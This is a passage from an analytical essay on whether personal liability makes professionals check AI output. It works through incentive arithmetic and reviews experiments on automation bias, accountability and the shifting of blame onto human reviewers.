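Checking is in the reviewer's own interest once more than 12.5% of uncaught errors lead to a penalty. Nobody knows the actual share for any profession, because nobody counts the errors that go unnoticed. It is probably low for British senior managers, since regulators have rarely won cases against them.

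The model leaves out other influences on whether people check. Many people check because they take pride in their work or would hate to hurt a patient, and someone who has just read about a colleague's public reprimand may act as though the risk were far above 5%. Employers can also discourage checking, as when Debby Day's slow reviews put her job at Cigna at risk.

### What a £5 record does

Now suppose the reviewer can spend £5 worth of time on a review record that makes them look careful and halves any penalty.

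| What the reviewer does | Time | Expected penalty | Total cost to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | £0 | £50 | £50 |
| Record only | £5 | £25 | £30 |
| Check only | £100 | £10 | £110 |
| Check and record | £105 | £5 | £110 |

The record saves £25 for someone who hasn't checked but only £5 for someone who has, because a careful reviewer leaves fewer errors to be penalised for. It therefore cuts the gain from checking from £40 to £20, so 25% of uncaught errors would have to lead to penalties before checking was worth the cost. The second row roughly describes the position of a doctor who signed PxDx refusals in batches.

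The record has this effect because investigators can't tell whether it reflects an actual check. If they could, and excused anyone who had really checked, checking would save the reviewer the full £50 and the threshold would fall to 10%. Most of the regimes offer this excuse on paper, since they require only reasonable care, but it encourages checking only if investigators can recognise that care.

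### When errors become rare

Better tools weaken the reviewer's incentive faster than they remove the need for review.

| Memos with a serious error | Harm that one check prevents | Saving to the reviewer | Share of uncaught errors that must lead to a penalty before checking pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | £320 | £40 | 12.5% |
| 1% | £160 | £20 | 25% |
| 0.5% | £80 | £10 | 50% |
| 0.1% | £16 | £2 | Even 100% is too low |

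Once the error rate falls below 0.625%, a £100 check prevents less than £100 of harm. Skipping it is then the right decision for everyone, and the firm should rely on samples and system checks instead. If regulators punished 15% of uncaught errors, however, reviewers would check at an error rate of 2% but stop once it fell below about 1.7%, when each check was still preventing £267 of harm. To make them stop at the right point, the average penalty for an uncaught error would have to equal the harm it does, which on these figures means punishing 40% of such errors.

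Rare errors are probably harder to catch as well. Someone who reviews ten memos a day sees about one bad memo a week at an error rate of 2%, but only one every twenty weeks at 0.1%. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found in an online fact-checking experiment that people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. That is sensible if confident predictions are nearly always right, but it means that people give the least attention to the AI's most confident mistakes.

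### Why invented cases get caught

Fabricated citations are unusually easy to detect. Anyone can look up whether a case exists, without legal training or knowledge of how the lawyer wrote the brief. The error also remains in a written document that goes to an opponent who is paid to find fault with it.

All of this makes liability work better than usual. Suppose that 2% of an AI tool's citations are fake, that looking one up costs £20 and catches nearly every fake, and that half of the uncaught fakes lead to a £3,000 penalty. Each lookup then saves the lawyer an average of about £30 in penalties, which is more than the £20 it costs.

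An argument might instead omit a recent Court of Appeal decision. Finding the omission takes two hours of independent research, which costs £480 at the same hourly rate. If this error is as common and the penalty as large, but the research catches 80% of omissions and only 2% of uncaught ones lead to a penalty, the research reduces the lawyer's expected penalty by less than £1.

Reviewers also have more trouble spotting errors when doing so requires understanding the material. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports, with errors planted by the researchers. Participants caught 82% of slips such as confusing two digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of figures that were in the right place but broke the rules on what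 to count, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. The participants were online workers, not professionals, but an accountant or engineer will also find a mistyped number more easily than a wrong assumption.

Lawyers' experience with fake cases is a poor guide to whether liability improves the rest of their work. The threat of sanctions gives them a good reason to look up citations but hardly any extra reason to question the argument. Correct citations might even hide some mistakes, because they make a brief look carefully reviewed, and the other side may then examine it less closely.

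Someone has to look for less visible errors. Suppose an employer has an independent colleague redo 15% of the memos from the original files, and the colleague finds 90% of the errors in them. This audit would expose 13.5% of uncaught errors, just above the 12.5% threshold in the first example, provided each exposed error led to the same £50,000 loss. If redoing a memo costs £300, the audit adds £45 to the average cost of a memo. The check and the audit would then together cost £145 per memo, much less than the £320 of harm that the check prevents.

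### How well people resist wrong advice

The model assumes that a reviewer who checks will catch 80% of errors. Experiments on automation bias suggest the real figure is often much lower, even when people know the machine can be wrong.

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students performed simulated flight tasks, such as watching gauges and tracking a target. Half of them had an automated aid that signaled when to act. The aid gave no signal for six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions that the instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them.

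The experimenters had told the students that the aid could fail and that the instruments were always right. The students also underestimated the aid, putting its reliability at about 81% when it was 94%. So overconfidence in the aid can't explain why they followed it. Watching every instrument was more work than waiting for a prompt.

Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 without it. An organisation that looked only at the total would be right to buy the aid, but might never notice that its staff had become worse at catching what the aid missed.

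Experience helps, though not always enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave radiologists breast scans with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. According to a 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read 50 scans each. The first ten ratings were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Scans rated correctly when the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
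|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The AI was fictitious and its error rate artificial, so these falls are a poor estimate of what happens in a hospital. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a smaller study of brain scans, found less effect on experts. Nine readers assessed 20 scans with and without AI. Where the AI wrongly reported an aneurysm, the inexperienced readers rated the scan "unremarkable" 19 times out of 30 without AI and 7 times out of 30 with it. The very experienced readers gave that rating 19 times out of 30 either way.

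Liability can make a junior doctor try harder, but it doesn't give them an expert's knowledge. A hospital that names a junior as the responsible reviewer may get a more anxious reviewer who catches few extra mistakes.

### Trials with language models

Training in how AI works has not solved the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial by researchers in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Doctors who received unaltered recommendations scored 84.9%, while those who received deliberate errors in three cases scored 73.3%. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, scores in those cases were about 23 percentage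 points lower.

Showing doctors the AI's sources produced a more mixed result. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 doctors answer dermatology questions, first alone and then with CORA, a system that finds medical sources and cites them in its answer. The doctors also had to judge whether each source supported the answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with CORA.

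Doctors who started with the right answer sometimes gave it up when CORA was wrong. When they thought that none of the sources supported CORA, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one source did, they kept it in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and the wrong answers that seemed well supported may have been more plausible anyway. But these doctors had looked at the sources and recorded a judgement about each, which is more than many review forms require, and doing so may have helped to persuade them of something false. A reviewer who traces a claim to its source also needs to ask whether that source is enough to settle the question.

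### Experiments that made people accountable

Psychologists studied accountability long before they applied it to AI, and they didn't find that it always improves judgement. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) examines when accountability weakens a bias, has no effect on it or makes it worse.

Whether personal liability makes people check seems to depend partly on what they have to account for. Under process accountability, they must explain how they reached a decision, and under outcome accountability, they answer for how it turned out. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) compared the two in three experiments. Process accountability consistently improved judgement in fairly simple tasks, but the advantage did not extend to complex ones, in which the meaning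 of one clue depended on another. Judging a loan memo or a diagnosis is often complex in this way.

*Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, by Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, also reviews the benefits of process accountability and points out blind spots in the research. An experimenter in a laboratory can watch the process, but a bank's regulator mostly sees documents about it, so a manager who is accountable for the process may end up being judged on those documents instead.

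Work on automated aids gives some support to the idea that accountability makes people check. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports on 52 students who identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, except when the experimenters had made them accountable. Accountability therefore helped more with the aid that needed more checking, but students in a short simulation may not behave like professionals who have reviewed many cases.

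Accountability had less effect on professional pilots. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly simulated flights with automated systems that sometimes failed. Telling pilots that they were accountable did not significantly change how they performed, but pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance checked the automation against other instruments more often. The researchers noticed this only after the experiment, and careful pilots may just be more likely to feel accountable. Dratsch also said in an interview with the Radiological Society of North America that making users feel accountable for their decisions can help to reduce automation bias. It is still unclear whether a penalty can make people feel accountable if they don't already.

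### Small stakes and extra effort

Financial incentives have had mixed effects. Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a £0.75 bonus if they finished among the most accurate 10%, but the bonus had no consistent effect. It may have been too small or too unlikely to matter, or participants may already have been doing their best.

A change to the form had a clearer effect. Some participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they said the AI was wrong, and they corrected it less often. They let more of the AI's mistakes through but also rejected fewer correct figures, so overall accuracy did not suffer. Many firms similarly make agreement the easier choice by asking staff to justify in writing any decision to overrule a tool. A firm could balance this by asking staff who agree to do comparable work, such as naming the page that supports the AI's main claim.

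Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) came closer to testing a penalty in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. In five experiments, 3,132 participants were asked obscure questions about films and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI nearly always got wrong. In one experiment, some participants gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one, with a reminder before every question.

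| | AI, no stakes | AI, with stakes | No AI, with stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 11% | 16% | 27% |
| Declined to answer | 2% | 8% | 41% |
| Requests for AI advice, out of six | 5.27 | 4.53 | – |

With money at stake, people asked for advice less often and got more answers right. But they still did much worse than people who had no AI, even though every wrong answer cost them ten cents. A lawyer has far more to lose from a mistake, but is far from certain to lose it. The AI was designed to be wrong, so the experiment can't show whether people would do better without a normal tool. It does suggest that a penalty alone won't restore people's willingness to say "I don't know", which is often what a good reviewer should say about an unfamiliar loan clause or an unclear scan.

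### Telling doctors that they are fully responsible

Liu and Wu varied responsibility directly in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*. In late 2025 and early 2026, they randomly divided Chinese doctors into four groups, and 24 in each passed the attention checks. Every doctor diagnosed ten written cases. For each case, they recorded a first answer, saw advice from GPT-5.2, and could change their answer if the advice differed from it.

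| What the doctors were told about responsibility | Correct final diagnoses |
|---|---|
| No particular allocation (control group) | 59.2% |
| The doctor is fully responsible | 59.6% |
| The doctor and the AI's developers share it equally | 49.6% |
| Prompts about responsibility when the doctor and the AI disagree | 71.7% |

Full responsibility made almost no difference. With groups this small, the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of 9 percentage points to a gain of 10, so a modest benefit remains possible. The apparent harm from sharing responsibility equally could also be due to chance, although doctors in that group were significantly worse at judging how sure they should be.

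The prompts raised doctors' scores by 12.5 points over the control group. Doctors who received them changed their answers more often than those with full responsibility, so part of the gain may have come from accepting good advice. But doctors who shared responsibility also changed their answers more often and scored much worse. The prompts therefore seem to have helped doctors decide which advice to accept, not just made them more willing to accept it.

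None of these doctors could lose a licence or a lawsuit. The experiment tested statements about responsibility, which are weaker than liability itself but close to what a policy or an annual attestation provides. When the doctor and the AI agreed, the system also went straight to the next case without a prompt, so nothing encouraged the doctor to consider whether both were wrong.

A larger trial should help to separate the effects of different parts of accountability. *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Dharanikota and Ilango, 2026) describes two planned experiments, each with about 400 people who forecast product demand using an AI tool. The first varies whether the participant or an outside team is responsible for the AI's errors. The second tests separately the effects of taking the blame, having one's performance monitored, and being able to challenge the AI.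 If monitoring matters more than blame, regulators would do better to inspect more work than to raise fines. The trial is due to end in December 2027.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states only that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. The experiments don't support a much stronger claim. Making people accountable sometimes helps, but among doctors, changes to the interface have had at least as large an effect as any statement about who is to blame.

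### Blame without control

If reviewers often can't catch the errors, punishing them may be unfair as well as ineffective. Critics call a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The named person takes the blame for a failure and so protects the company that built the tool and the executives who set the workload, although both had more control over the result.

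JOLT Digest, published by a Harvard law journal, similarly argues that if a regulation requires a person to do something people can't do reliably, the firm will break it just by operating the system. The reviewer becomes a "liability sponge", blamed for ignoring the AI when it was right and for following it when it was wrong.

A related objection is that a human signature can make a bad tool acceptable. Suppose a city would not let software with a 10% error rate refuse housing benefits by itself, but buys it on the condition that a caseworker approves each refusal. If the caseworker has 90 seconds per case and catches one error in five, 8% of decisions are still wrong, but the city can now cite the review as a safeguard and blame the caseworker for mistakes. Without the approval rule, it might have had to fix the software or do without it.

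Some of this criticism applies to European law. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and providers must enable the people overseeing them to be aware of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier describe responsibility for reducing the bias as unevenly divided between providers and the organisations that use the systems. Awareness is a weak remedy in any case. Skitka's students knew that their aid was fallible and the doctors in Pakistan had taken a course, but both groups still showed the bias.

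The best reply is that liability doesn't have to fall on the person with the least control. A senior manager can hire more reviewers, test the tool or refuse to buy it, and the reasonable steps test covers those decisions. Courts have also distinguished between people by their authority. In Ayinde, for example, the judges cleared the paralegal but referred the supervising solicitor. The objection is much stronger against a rule that makes the caseworker liable, or a medical director whose employer sets the pace of work.

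Making only the developer liable would give users less reason to check. *Advisory algorithms and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2022) presents an economic model of a company that sells an advisory algorithm and a user who can rely on it or think for themselves. Strict liability, under which someone pays for harm however careful they were, can work badly whether it falls on the user or the company. For instance, a user who overestimates the algorithm's accuracy also underestimates the chance of having to pay. A negligence rule generally did best in the model. It also addresses part of the crumple zone objection, because a reviewer who took reasonable care should not have to pay for an error that no competent person would have caught.

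But negligence law doesn't stop the city from buying the bad software. To prevent that, the city should have to show that human review works before relying on it, by giving caseworkers old cases with known errors and counting how many they catch in 90 seconds. If they catch one in five, human review is not a good reason to approve the tool.

### Too much caution

Liability can also make people too careful. The Treasury Committee seems to have heard that liability was discouraging some financial firms from using AI, and doctors have long worried that fear of lawsuits leads to unnecessary tests. Direct evidence about defensive use of AI is much more limited than the evidence about automation bias. Doctors may be wrong to fear that following AI is legally dangerous. Tacconelli and colleagues note that earlier American experiments suggest lay jurors are more likely to hold doctors liable for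 rejecting AI advice.

People who don't trust a good tool also make mistakes. In the trial by Chanda and colleagues, doctors gave up a correct answer in 17 cases where CORA was wrong, but stayed wrong in 61 cases where CORA was right. A threat that made doctors more suspicious of every suggestion might have prevented some of the 17 mistakes and added to the 61. Agarwal and colleagues likewise found that people gave AI predictions too little weight, largely because they were overconfident in their own judgement.

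Even careful reviewers can be penalised if regulators punish errors without asking how they happened. On the figures in the first example, someone who checks 1,000 memos a year would still miss four serious errors. If each has a 5% chance of leading to a £50,000 penalty, the reviewer can expect one such penalty every five years on average, despite checking every memo. Many sensible people would turn down that job or refuse to use the tool.

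Raising the penalty makes this worse. At a 5% chance of punishment, F would have to reach £125,000 before the £100 check broke even for the reviewer. That reviewer would then have just as much reason to check memos in which an error would do only £1,000 of harm, where the check prevents £16 of expected harm, a net loss of £84. A £12,500 penalty for half of all uncaught errors would create the same incentive as £125,000 at 5%. The smaller penalty would be much less likely to ruin one unlucky person, but somebody would have to find far more of the errors.
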